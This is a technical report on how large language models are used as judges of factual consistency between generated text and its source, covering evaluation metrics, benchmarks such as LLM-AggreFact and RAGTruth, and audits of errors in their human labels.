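# Factual consistency evaluation of generated text: why strong LLM judges do well at it and where they still fail

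## What factual consistency is and how its judges are tested

Factual consistency evaluation checks whether a generated text states only what its source supports. The source is the material the text must be based on, such as the article being summarized or the passages retrieved for a language model to use in answering a question. Many papers call factual consistency faithfulness or groundedness. Language models produce such texts far faster than people can check them against their sources, so developers increasingly use another language model, called a judge, to do the checking (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*).

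Take this invented source:

> The council approved the bridge repair on 4 March. The work will cost £2.1 million and close one lane for six weeks. Ahmed, a councillor, voted against it because of the cost. On 9 March the contractor withdrew.

A language model summarises it like this:

> Bristol's council approved the £2.1 million bridge repair on 4 March after the contractor withdrew. The bridge will close for six weeks. Ahmed voted against it.

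The summary makes seven claims, that is, seven statements that a reader can check against the source one at a time.

| | Claim | What the source contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The council approved the repair on 4 March | The same | Supported |
| 2 | The council is Bristol's | No place name | Source silent |
| 3 | The repair costs £2.1 million | The same | Supported |
| 4 | The contractor withdrew | The same | Supported |
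| 5 | The approval came after the withdrawal | Approval on 4 March, withdrawal on 9 March | Contradicted |
| 6 | The bridge will close for six weeks | One lane will close for six weeks | Contradicted |
| 7 | Ahmed voted against the repair | The same | Supported |

Four claims pass. The other three count as unsupported because the source either contradicts them (5 and 6) or doesn't address them (2).

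These three errors take different work to find. "Bristol" does not appear in the source. The closure error gets the event and its duration right but names the wrong thing as closing. The order error is harder to find because the source contains both events and only the word "after" is wrong, so a checker has to compare a date in the first sentence with a date in the last. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, sorted summary errors into seven categories. Under their scheme, these three are respectively an out-of-article error, an entity error and a discourse link error.

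A contradicted claim can also look sensible by itself. Kumar and colleagues describe a real case in which a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not answer the question, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge given only the reply found nothing wrong with it in any of three runs.

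### Supported is not the same as true

Factuality means truth about the world, whatever the source contains, so a claim can be factual or factually consistent without being both. If the bridge does stand in Bristol, claim 2 is true but unsupported. If the newspaper got the price wrong, claim 3 is false but still consistent. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a passage lists Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone checking summaries would mark the answer as a contradiction, while someone checking general knowledge would mark it correct.

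Terminology varies between papers, so a paper's definition is a better guide than its title to what it measures. A recent survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), separates "factuality hallucination" from "faithfulness hallucination", which matches the distinction in this report. Pagnoni and colleagues, however, use "factuality" to mean agreement with the article, and Honovich and colleagues (2022), in *TRUE*, use "consistent", "grounded", "faithful" and "factual" interchangeably.

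*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) shows where the two criteria differ, using answers to general-knowledge questions with a short reference answer as the source. Under the faithfulness criterion, an answer fails if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under the correctness criterion, it fails only if a claim conflicts with the reference, or if a specific claim such as a date, name or number is false. A correct answer with nothing added passes both criteria. A wrong answer fails both, as does a correct answer with a false detail added. A correct answer with a true detail added, which "Bristol" could be, fails the faithfulness criterion but passes the correctness criterion.

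Researchers disagree about how to judge these additions. Honovich and colleagues fail them all, arguing that deciding what is true in general depends on what the person deciding knows and believes. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, would accept background knowledge if it is correct. Their data give some support to both positions. Over 90% of what their summarisation systems added from outside the article was erroneous, which favours strictness, though these 2020 systems were much weaker than today's. But 77% of the reference summaries written by BBC journalists also contained something the article did not support, and the researchers presumed these additions were true. Liu and colleagues are lenient in a different way. They class a claim as true, false or unknown relative to the chosen reference and count only false claims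 as hallucinations, so "Bristol" would pass.

The strict rule is more practical for a judge that has only one document, because the judge needs nothing else to apply it. To accept "Bristol", the judge would need a second source and would have to decide whether to trust it.

Maynez and colleagues also distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which misuse material in the source, from extrinsic ones, which add material from outside it. These definitions don't quite match how later authors often use the terms, with "intrinsic" meaning that the source contradicts a claim and "extrinsic" that it neither confirms nor contradicts it. For example, one system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" about an article that mentioned Khan and the mayoralty. The researchers counted this as intrinsic, although the article neither confirmed nor contradicted it.

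### What does the judging

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted with the source, the text to be checked and an instruction such as "Does the source support every statement in this text?" It returns a verdict, often with a reason, and needs no extra training for the task. It can judge the whole text in one step or answer several smaller yes/no questions.

The wording of the instruction given to a judge matters a good deal. Valjakka and colleagues had a person label 900 question-answer pairs for factual correctness and ran seven LLM judges on them with different prompts. For most combinations of judge and answering model, asking the judge to assess correctness instead of faithfulness brought its verdicts closer to the labels and reduced the share of errors that were false alarms. The effect varied even among frontier judges, so capability alone did not remove it. Some apparent mistakes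 therefore arise because the judge applies a different rule from the annotators.

An entailment model is far smaller and does only one task, called natural language inference (NLI). Developers train it on pairs of passages to estimate the probability that the first supports the second, contradicts it, or is neutral on it. To check factual consistency, they use the source as the first passage and the claim as the second. A good entailment model would return "supports" for Ahmed's vote, "contradicts" for the closure of the bridge and "neutral" for Bristol.

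Developers turn those probabilities into a verdict in different ways. Honovich and colleagues use the probability of support as the score. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, cut the source into overlapping pieces of different sizes. They take the highest probability of support from any piece and subtract the highest probability of contradiction from any piece. A claim the source doesn't address has a low probability of both, so it scores near zero, which they treat as unsupported. Tang and colleagues (2024), in *MiniCheck*, sort claims only into supported and unsupported, because contradictions were rare in their data. Two categories are enough for filtering out bad summaries but less useful to an editor, who would correct "after" but might look up "Bristol" and keep it.

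ROUGE, an older method that Lin introduced in *ROUGE* (2004), scores a generated summary by counting the words, word sequences and word pairs it shares with summaries written by people. It ordinarily doesn't use the source. Comparing the summary with the source instead would still not test consistency reliably, because a false sentence can share more words with the source than a true one. In the bridge summary, 24 of the 26 words occur in the source, all except "Bristol's" and "after". Every word of the false sentence "The bridge will close for six weeks" comes from the source, while only half the words of the true sentence "The repair got the go-ahead in early March" do.

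Honovich and colleagues tested consistency metrics on 11 existing datasets, comparing each generated text with its source. They evaluated each metric by the area under the ROC curve, which is the percentage chance that it scores a random consistent text above a random inconsistent one, so 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order (gaps allowed), averaged 69 on nine of the datasets, against 82 for an entailment model. On one set of claims paired with Wikipedia evidence, ROUGE-L scored 50 and the entailment model 93. Word order does help ROUGE-L detect some errors. In a dataset where swapped names turn "produced by Tommy Lee" into "produced by Michael Beinhorn", ROUGE-L scored 82, while a plain count of shared words scored 51.

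### Testing a judge against people

To test a judge, researchers collect texts with their sources, ask people to label the texts for consistency, and compare the judge's verdicts with the labels. A label may apply to a claim, a sentence or the whole text. Annotators are usually told to apply the strict rule, so the labels reflect it. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), for example, requires that a consistent statement "does not introduce any errors, new entities, or unsupported information". "Bristol" is a new entity, so the bridge summary would be labeled inconsistent under this rule even if the source supported everything else in it.

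Now imagine a judge that reads the bridge summary and flags two claims, "Bristol" and Ahmed's vote.

| | Judge flags | Judge leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims (3) | Bristol | The order, the closure |
| Supported claims (4) | Ahmed's vote | The date, the cost, the withdrawal |

Recall is the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags, here 1 of 3, or 0.33. Specificity is the share of supported claims that it does not flag, here 3 of 4, or 0.75. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two, (0.33 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.54. This is barely above 0.5, the score a judge would get by guessing at random, flagging every claim, or flagging none.

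Plain accuracy would hide that. The imagined judge is right about four of the seven claims, and so is a judge that never flags anything. The problem grows when errors are rare. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on 1,000 responses, 83 of which violated a safety policy. One judge missed 20 of the violations and another missed 36. The second raised fewer false alarms, and since most responses were harmless, its accuracy was higher, 0.90 to 0.85. The first judge had the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75.

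Collot and colleagues argue for the measure on the grounds that people mostly use judges to compare systems. If a share *x* of a system's claims are unsupported, the judge will flag a share equal to recall × *x* plus (1 − specificity) × (1 − *x*). The difference between the shares it flags for two systems is therefore the true difference multiplied by (recall + specificity − 1). This factor, known as Youden's J, is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. For the imagined judge it is 1/12, so if one summariser's rate of unsupported claims were 12 points higher than another's, this judge would show a gap of one point. The calculation assumes that the judge errs at the same rate on both systems, which Collot and colleagues acknowledge may not hold if a judge favours text from its own model family.

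Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which errors a judge misses. The imagined judge caught the only claim that the source doesn't address and missed both claims that the source contradicts. Another judge could have caught the error about the closure, missed "Bristol", and still scored 0.54.

Some judges return a grade instead of a yes or no. For these, researchers often report a rank correlation, usually Spearman's, which compares how the judge's scores and the human scores rank the texts. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Maynez and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between an entailment model's scores and human labels of faithfulness, against 0.16 to 0.20 for the ROUGE variants. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of clinical trial summaries, the highest correlation between an entailment score and human faithfulness scores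 was 0.30, on 51 annotated pairs, and the correlations were weakest for the rating of unsupported claims.

A judge's scores can have a high rank correlation with human scores even when its verdicts are useless. If people give three summaries 5, 3 and 1 out of 10 and the judge gives them 9, 8 and 7, the rank correlation is 1, but with a pass mark of 6 the judge passes all three summaries and people fail them all. Honovich and colleagues object in particular to correlations computed over whole systems, which are little help in deciding whether to trust a judge on a single text.

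Cohen's kappa is the other common measure. It takes the rate at which two labellers agree, subtracts the rate expected if each had placed its own number of flags at random, and divides by the largest possible difference. The imagined judge agrees with the labels on 57% of claims and would agree on 53% by chance, so its kappa is 0.09. Collot and colleagues advise against choosing judges by kappa because it changes with how common errors are in the test set.

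Kappa and similar statistics remain useful for measuring how well human annotators agree with each other. In *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark for questions about long documents, annotators of factual consistency agreed with the majority label 92% of the time, and their agreement corrected for chance (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.61. Pagnoni and colleagues had three people label each of 4,942 summary sentences and got almost the same results, 91% and 0.58. The best judge in *DocScope*, Qwen3.6-Plus, reached a kappa of 0.88 with the human labels, and GPT-5.5 reached 0.79. These figures are not directly comparable with the annotators' 0.61, since the statistics differ. Still, when annotators disagree this much, some of a judge's measured errors will be cases on which careful people differ.

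## The benchmarks, the scores and the errors in the labels

Research on factual consistency often uses four test sets: QAGS, SummEval, LLM-AggreFact and RAGTruth. Each pairs generated texts with their sources and human labels. They differ in who did the labelling and in how much text each label covers, from a few words to a whole summary.

### QAGS and SummEval

QAGS (2020) contains 235 multi-sentence summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 239 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, all written by models. According to *RubriX* (2026), three crowd workers labelled each summary, but *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) calls the labellers experts. It adds that in the CNN part, the three labellers answered yes or no for each sentence separately.

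SummEval (2021) contains 1,600 news summaries from many systems. Three experts and five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) reproduces one record in which all three experts gave a summary 1 for consistency but 4, 2 and 3 for fluency, which shows that a moderately fluent summary can still misrepresent its article.

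Honovich and colleagues converted SummEval and QAGS to pass/fail labels for their collection of 11 datasets, but used different rules. A SummEval summary passes only if all three experts gave it a 5. A QAGS summary passes if, for each sentence, at least two of three workers judged it consistent. If each annotator independently has a 5% chance of wrongly marking down a flawless text, the SummEval rule fails 14% of flawless summaries, while the QAGS rule fails fewer than 1% of flawless sentences.

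Researchers often skip the pass/fail labels and report a judge's rank correlation with the experts' ratings. On SummEval's consistency ratings, that correlation is fragile because it depends almost entirely on whether the judge scores some 294 flawed summaries below the rest. The ratings average 0.92 of the scale. Honovich and colleagues' rule passes only summaries that received a 5 from every expert, and 81.6% pass. The other 18.4% are the flawed ones. About two thirds of all pairs (0.816², or 0.67) therefore consist of two flawless summaries, which the experts rated equally, so these pairs have no ordering for a judge to match. Nine in ten of the remaining pairs contain one flawless summary and one flawed one.

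The correlation also depends on how finely the judge scores, so two judges that are equally good at finding errors can get very different correlations. Suppose a judge puts every flawed summary below every flawless one and ranks the flawed ones exactly as the experts did. If it gives all the flawless summaries the same top score, its Spearman correlation is 1. If it gives every summary a slightly different score, the correlation can't exceed √(1 − 0.816³), or about 0.68, because the judge has ranked 1,306 summaries that the experts scored equally. This matters in practice because G-Eval, a common way of prompting judges, produces finely graded scores by weighting each possible rating by the probability the model assigns to it.

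### LLM-AggreFact and RAGTruth

Tang, Laban and Durrett published LLM-AggreFact in 2024 together with MiniCheck, their small checking model. The benchmark put ten existing datasets into one format, with a document, a claim and a label of supported or unsupported for each item. They chose datasets in which people had labelled naturally occurring errors rather than planted ones. Language models wrote most of the claims, for example in summaries of news articles and meetings or in answers to questions. The exception is WiCE, which checks sentences from Wikipedia against the pages they cite. The maintainers later added RAGTruth as an eleventh dataset, and LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* describes the annotators of all eleven as experts.

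A claim in LLM-AggreFact is usually one sentence, which typically makes two to four separate statements. One example in *MiniCheck* is the claim that some airlines regard weather and labour problems as beyond their control, but experts disagree. In the source interview, the expert accepts the point about weather and disputes only the one about labour. The interview therefore supports three of the four statements, but the claim as a whole is unsupported. The AggreFact-CNN portion gives one label to a whole summary of several sentences.

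RAGTruth has the most detailed labels of the four. Annotators marked the exact words in each answer that conflicted with the source or had no basis in it, and classed each error as evident or subtle. *LettuceDetect* (2025) gives an example that they marked as an evident conflict: the source had "lowest 75% or highest 25%" and the answer had "highest 75%". The dataset holds 17,790 responses to 2,965 prompts, which ask for answers to everyday questions using retrieved passages, descriptions of businesses from Yelp data, or news summaries. Six models, all now old, wrote the responses: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B (*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, 2025).

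The error rate depends on how much text is judged at once. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts a RAGTruth answer as faulty if annotators marked any words in it, which makes 29.6% of the question-answering responses faulty. LLM-AggreFact uses smaller pieces of text from the same dataset, and annotators had found errors in only 8% of the pieces in its test set.

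### Judges' scores since 2024

A system's score on LLM-AggreFact is the unweighted mean of its balanced accuracy on each dataset. RAGTruth has 16,371 of the 29,320 test claims and WiCE has only 358, so one WiCE claim counts about as much as 46 RAGTruth claims. AggreFact-CNN has 57 unsupported claims, so changing the verdict on one of them moves that dataset's score by 0.9 points and the overall average by 0.08.

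GPT-4 had the highest average score in *MiniCheck* (2024), at 75.3, compared with 74.1 for Claude 3 Opus and 69.6 for GPT-3.5. The largest MiniCheck model scored 74.7 at less than 1/400 of GPT-4's cost. A later model from the same line led the leaderboard for a time with 77.4, according to *Bespoke-MiniCheck*, a page by its developer, Bespoke Labs.

The newest figures come from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026). The best published average on the leaderboard on 15 November 2026 was 79.45, for Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max. Hobbs and Hinson's own system, a product of their company that combines the verdicts of three models, scored 79.51. Changing the verdict on a single unsupported claim in AggreFact-CNN would move the average by more than this 0.06-point lead. Hobbs and Hinson give their score a 95% interval of 78.5 to 80.5 and treat the two systems as tied. The five best published systems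 are within one point of each other, so their order means little.

| Dataset | Text checked | Test claims | Labelled unsupported | GPT-4, 2024 | nimble-v4-max, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries | 558 | 10% | 66.7 | 67.6 |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 558 | 49% | 76.5 | 78.6 |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | Interview summaries | 726 | 24% | 71.4 | 73.3 |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Meeting summaries | 772 | 19% | 79.9 | 82.4 |
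| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences | 358 | 69% | 80.4 | 87.1 |
| REVEAL | Steps in chains of reasoning | 1,710 | 77% | 87.8 | 89.0 |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from AI search engines | 1,088 | 27% | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| FactCheck-GPT | Single facts from model answers | 1,566 | 76% | 79.9 | 80.2 |
| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | 3,702 | 20% | 59.2 | 60.4 |
| LFQA | Long answers to questions | 1,911 | 41% | 83.1 | 89.0 |
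| RAGTruth | Answers, descriptions and summaries | 16,371 | 8% | not included | 90.5 |

On the benchmark's original ten datasets, the average score rose about three points in two years, from 75.3 for GPT-4 to 78.4 for nimble-v4-max. Most of that gain comes from ClaimVerify, WiCE and LFQA, while scores on AggreFact-CNN, ExpertQA and FactCheck-GPT have hardly changed. The overall average for nimble-v4-max is 79.45, about four points above GPT-4's, but it includes RAGTruth, a dataset on which judges score well and which was added after GPT-4 was tested.

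The systems at the top of the leaderboard are mostly "decision models", which return a probability for a fixed question and write no text. General-purpose LLMs do about as well. An unnamed one that Hobbs and Hinson used scored 79.6 by itself on a sample of 2,992 test claims. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 73.8 at low reasoning effort and 74.1 at high effort on 495 claims from the benchmark's development set.

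Those scores are lower than GPT-4's in 2024, but they don't show that judges have got worse. The decision model Jev scored 73.3 on the same 495 claims and 78.7 on the full test set. If the sample lowered Astra's score by as much as Jev's, Astra would score about 79 on the full set. The sample also has only four unsupported claims from RAGTruth, and the 95% intervals are about ten points wide. Astra also had instructions not to write out any reasoning, and at low effort it used no hidden reasoning on 407 of the 495 claims.

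Jev and Astra had similar averages, but Jev passed 23% of the unsupported claims in that sample and Astra passed 14%. In Hobbs and Hinson's sample, one decision model had a recall of 68% and a specificity of 90%, while the general-purpose LLM had about 80% on both. Their balanced accuracies differed by one point, but a publisher who wants to catch errors before publication would have good reason to prefer the LLM.

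### Do the judges or the labels set the limit?

Kumar and colleagues drew 100 claims from each of the eleven datasets, balanced between supported and unsupported, and gave them to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. With access to the source, the three judges scored between 0.775 and 0.795 (without it, none scored above 0.59). Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet all three scores are within two points of each other. Either the same claims are hard for all three models, or errors in the labels are lowering all their scores.

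Some of the errors are certainly the judges' own, and we can show this without relying on the labels. If a claim has a right answer and two judges give opposite verdicts on it, one of them must be wrong. Jev and Astra gave opposite verdicts on 75 of the 495 claims (15.2%), so their error rates must add up to at least 15.2%, an average of at least 7.6% each.

The figures from do Rosario and Atef also imply that both judges disagreed with the label on 66 claims, or 13%. For each of these claims, either both judges made the same mistake or the label is wrong, and people would have to recheck the claim to tell which.

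### What the audits found

Atasoy and colleagues did this for SummEval and the CNN part of QAGS. They asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to quote an unsupported passage from each summary, or answer "none", and to give a reason. When the two models and the original label did not all agree, two of the researchers independently re-examined the summary. Both could see the label and the two models' reasons. They reviewed all 41 such cases in QAGS and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

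The researchers overturned 22 of the 235 QAGS labels (9.4%) and 78 of the 100 SummEval labels they reviewed. If they overturned the other 142 disputed SummEval labels at the same rate, about 12% of the whole dataset would change. Most of the overturned labels were for summaries marked consistent that the researchers thought were inconsistent. When both models contradicted a label, the researchers agreed with the models 71% of the time in QAGS and 87% of the time in SummEval.

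GPT-5 Mini's accuracy rose from 86.0% to 90.2% and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2% when measured against the revised QAGS labels. Atasoy and colleagues estimate gains of 2.3 and 3.8 points for SummEval, but their own case-by-case decisions imply larger gains, so the QAGS figures are more reliable.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) audited LLM-AggreFact in a similar way in *Verifying the Verifiers*. After using an LLM to discard statements too vague to check, they took 1,749 claims from the benchmark's eleven datasets and three others. About half were labelled unsupported. Four LLMs judged each claim, and at least one contradicted the human label on 40% of the claims. Three further LLM checks narrowed these to 344 claims for which the reasoning against the label was complete, coherent and justified at each step. Two researchers then read each one, which took about four minutes, and recorded whether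 the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about the case was debatable.

Of the 1,749 claims, they found 117 (6.7%) with wrong labels and 159 (9.1%) that were ambiguous. In the remaining 68 cases they examined, the label was right and the model was wrong. After correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous claims, they rescored nine models by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages the two results. Every score rose by 8 to 13 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 76.0 to 86.0 and OpenAI's o1 from 72.7 to 85.4. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck gained least and fell from second place to fifth, behind three larger models it had previously outscored.

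Two re-annotations of RAGTruth suggest that its annotators missed many errors. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, RAGTruth++, in which two annotators independently reviewed 408 of the answers and the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then made a larger version themselves, covering 2,675 answers. Two of the researchers reviewed each of the 1,546 answers where an LLM disagreed with the original annotation, and the new version has 1.68 times as many cases of unsupported or contradicted text as the original.

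The tenfold increase probably comes partly from a stricter definition of an error. Seo and colleagues' audit included 100 RAGTruth claims, 50 with each label, and ended with 50 supported, 43 unsupported and 7 ambiguous. That doesn't suggest that the original labels missed many errors, although the sample left out statements that were too vague to check. Which judge scores better also depends on which re-annotation is used. When Yu and colleagues ran their checking method with two different models, GLM-4.7 beat GPT-4o mini on RAGTruth++ (F1 of 0.89 against 0.78) but lost to it on the larger version (0.80 against 0.85). This isn't a clean comparison, because the samples differ.

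Three of these audits, all except RAGTruth++, searched for errors only where a model had contradicted the label. This reduces the work, but it misses wrong labels that raise the models' scores. If annotators and models both overlook a subtle error, the label stays unchanged and the models' answers still count as correct. Yu and colleagues checked 70 of the cases in which the LLM and the original annotation agreed, and found more than 98% of them correct. The other two audits accepted such cases without checking, so their corrected scores are likely to be somewhat too high.

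### Wrong labels and honest disagreement

A label is wrong if careful people would give it up once they saw the evidence. If they would still disagree, the case is ambiguous, and changing the label just replaces one defensible answer with another. Of the auditors discussed here, only Seo and colleagues counted the two separately, and they found more ambiguous cases than wrong labels.

In one of their examples, a claim uses "Red Devils" where the article has "United", so whether a reader accepts it may depend on knowing that the Red Devils are Manchester United. In other ambiguous cases, a phrase had two meanings, the source gave only part of a name, or a claim rounded 1000.3 to 1000. The most common kind, at 38%, came from something incomplete or indirect in the source. Even the researchers found these judgements difficult, and the two readers of a claim agreed only 52% of the time on the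 first pass.

Judges agree more often when ambiguous claims are removed. o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with each other on 85% of the cleaned claims but only 69% of the ambiguous ones. When Seo and colleagues used the original labels, o1 scored just 9.4 on the ambiguous claims, below the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B at 13.5. They suggest this is because the datasets treat ambiguity differently, but the way the claims were selected probably explains more of the result. A claim could enter the ambiguous group only if a strong model had contradicted its label, so another strong model was likely to contradict it too.

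Training annotators reduces these differences but doesn't remove them. For the benchmark in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators went through two rounds of training and gave each sentence one of four labels. A single annotator was right about 77% of the time, rising to 89% when two annotators agreed. Some of the mistakes may not matter for a yes/no judgement of faithfulness, because two of the labels, "contradicted" and "not mentioned", count as unfaithful.

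### Whether explanations sway the adjudicators

People who see a model's argument before deciding may defer to it. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that the models' reasons and quoted passages could influence the adjudicators, and their tie-breaking rule gave the models still more weight. If the two adjudicators could not settle a case by discussion, a majority vote decided it, counting each adjudicator's judgment, the original label and each of the two models' answers. Because the adjudicators were split, the models' answer always won when the two models agreed.

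The adjudicators accepted the models' reports of errors more often than their findings of no error, which is consistent with deference to the models. When a model reported an error missing from the original label, the adjudicators agreed in 16 of 17 cases in QAGS and 56 of 61 in SummEval. When a model found no errors in a summary originally labelled inconsistent, they agreed in only 6 of 24 cases in QAGS and 22 of 39 in SummEval. But independent judgment could have produced the same pattern, because a model reporting an error quoted a passage that was easy to compare with the article, whereas confirming that a summary has no errors means checking all of it.

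Seo and colleagues' audit is better evidence against simply deferring to LLM judges. Its readers saw only arguments that had passed three LLM checks, which should have been the most convincing. The readers fully accepted 34% of these arguments, rejected 20% and called the rest ambiguous.

Neither audit had a control group that saw the same cases without the arguments, so the share of overturned labels in both audits could be too high by an unknown amount. Adding such a group, along with some cases that include model-written arguments for a verdict known to be wrong, would measure the arguments' effect directly.

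### How high a judge can score

Wrong labels limit how high any judge can score. Suppose half the claims are unsupported and 15% of the labels, chosen at random, are wrong. A perfect judge disagrees with every wrong label and scores 0.85. A judge that is right 92% of the time scores 0.92 × 0.85 + 0.08 × 0.15 = 0.79. The second product covers the claims on which the judge and the label are both wrong and therefore match. So a score at the top of Kumar and colleagues' range could come from a judge that is wrong on only 8% of claims.

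The 15% is an assumption. The table replaces it with the measured rates, keeping the classes balanced and the errors random.

| Share of labels wrong | Where the figure comes from | Score of a perfect judge | True accuracy of a judge that scores 0.795 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | Wrong labels in Seo and colleagues' sample | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 9.4% | QAGS labels that Atasoy and colleagues overturned | 0.91 | 0.86 |
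| 11% | Two trained annotators who agree, in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 12% | SummEval labels, extended from 100 cases | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 15% | Assumption | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 23% | One trained annotator alone | 0.77 | Impossible |

Seo and colleagues' row is the most relevant because their sample, like Kumar and colleagues', came largely from LLM-AggreFact and had balanced classes. If 6.7% of the labels are wrong, those errors explain about a fifth of the gap between 0.795 and a perfect score. If the labels on ambiguous claims are also no better than chance, the effective error rate rises to 11% and label errors explain about two fifths of the gap. The 15% assumption is close to the 16% of claims that were either mislabeled or ambiguous, but it treats every ambiguous label as an error. Seo and colleagues warn against applying their 16% to the full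 datasets because they had filtered and rebalanced the claims.

On the cleaned data, the best judge was o1 with a few worked examples in its prompt, which scored 88.7. Without examples, the best was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 86.0. These are older models, and newer ones may do better. If roughly right, these scores also suggest that label errors account for a substantial part of the plateau and the judges' own mistakes for more of it.

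Real labelling errors are not random, though, because they tend to fall on difficult claims, where judges also go wrong. If annotators and judges miss the same errors, the judges' wrong answers are counted as correct and the table's estimates of true accuracy are too high. If annotators mislabel claims that judges usually get right, the estimates are too low.

The ceiling also drops sharply when unsupported claims are rare, as they are in several of the leaderboard's datasets. Suppose that 56 of 1,000 claims are truly unsupported and that 5% of all labels are wrong. About 100 claims are then labeled "unsupported", 53 of them correctly and 47 wrongly. A perfect judge flags only 53 of those 100, so its measured recall is 0.53. Its specificity is close to 1, so its balanced accuracy is 0.76. If the classes were balanced, the same 5% of errors would reduce its balanced accuracy only to 0.95.

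AggreFact-CNN has about this mix, with 10% of its claims labelled unsupported, and nimble-v4-max scores 67.6 on it. Seo and colleagues began with 47 of its claims labelled "unsupported" and ended with 21. The number of "unsupported" claims also fell considerably in ExpertQA (from 50 to 29), the two TofuEval datasets and ClaimVerify. nimble-v4-max averages 72 on those five datasets, against 86 on the other six. Part of this pattern comes from the method, because datasets on which models score badly produce more disagreements to inspect, but two people had to agree before any label changed. Poor labels are a likely reason scores on AggreFact-CNN and ExpertQA have barely changed since GPT-4.

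Errors in the labels limit how high an accurate judge can score, and a judge can exceed that limit only by reproducing the annotators' mistakes. The test labels are public, and Hobbs and Hinson concede that any system on the leaderboard may have seen them in training. As scores approach the limit, a further gain of a point or two could come from a better judge or from one that has learned these annotators' mistakes.

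## Why a supplied source makes the judgement easier

A judge with the council article in its prompt can check whether the bridge repair costs £2.1 million by finding the sentence about cost and comparing the two figures. A judge without the article has no way to determine the cost of one repair in an unnamed town, so it can only assess whether the figure is plausible, and £2.1 million would be just as plausible if the article's figure were £3.4 million.

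There are two main reasons to expect LLM judges to do well at factual consistency. The evidence is in the prompt, so gaps in the model's knowledge should matter little. The question also has a yes/no answer under a fixed rule, so the judge doesn't have to decide whether to deduct one point or two for a fault. It only has to compare two texts, though this isn't always simple, as the wrong "after" in the bridge summary showed.

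Rating the same summary for relevance is different because nothing in the article settles what the summary should include. A reader who follows council politics would want it to mention Ahmed's vote, while a commuter would want the lane closure. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, reports that SummEval's experts agreed most on consistency, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80, compared with 0.55 for coherence and 0.40 for relevance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The same experts, with the same training, rated all three qualities, so the gap probably comes from the questions. The 16 LLM judges in the paper also matched the experts better on the qualities where the experts agreed more.

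The choice of judge seems to matter less than one might expect when the source is in the prompt. Hsiao ran ten LLMs on 2,700 items from nine of LLM-AggreFact's datasets. With a plain prompt, all ten had a balanced accuracy between 80.6% and 83.3%. GPT-4o, from August 2024, and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, tied at 81.3%. Label errors may be hiding some of the difference between them.

### The same judges with and without the source

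If LLM judges do well mainly because they have the source, removing it should make their judgements much worse, and a better model shouldn't make up the loss. Kumar and colleagues tested both predictions by giving three LLMs the same texts and instructions with and without the source.

Giving the judges the source raised their balanced accuracy on 1,100 LLM-AggreFact claims from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on all eleven datasets. Its balanced accuracy rose from 0.575 to 0.795, and the share of supported claims it wrongly flagged fell from 43% to 15%. These figures imply that it caught about 58% of unsupported claims without the source and about 74% with it.

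In the RAGTruth test, the judge had to quote any incorrect text in an answer, not just give a yes or no. The test used 250 answers with errors and 50 without. The score, F1, combines the share of the annotators' marked text that the judge quoted with the share of the judge's quoted text that the annotators had marked.

| Judge | F1 without the source | F1 with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 |
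| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

Without the source, Opus, the strongest of the three judges, did worse than Gemini, the cheapest, did with it. When all three could read the source, Opus had a clear lead, though it had no clear lead on LLM-AggreFact. Asking judges to find the exact words seems to separate strong ones from weak ones better than asking for a yes/no verdict.

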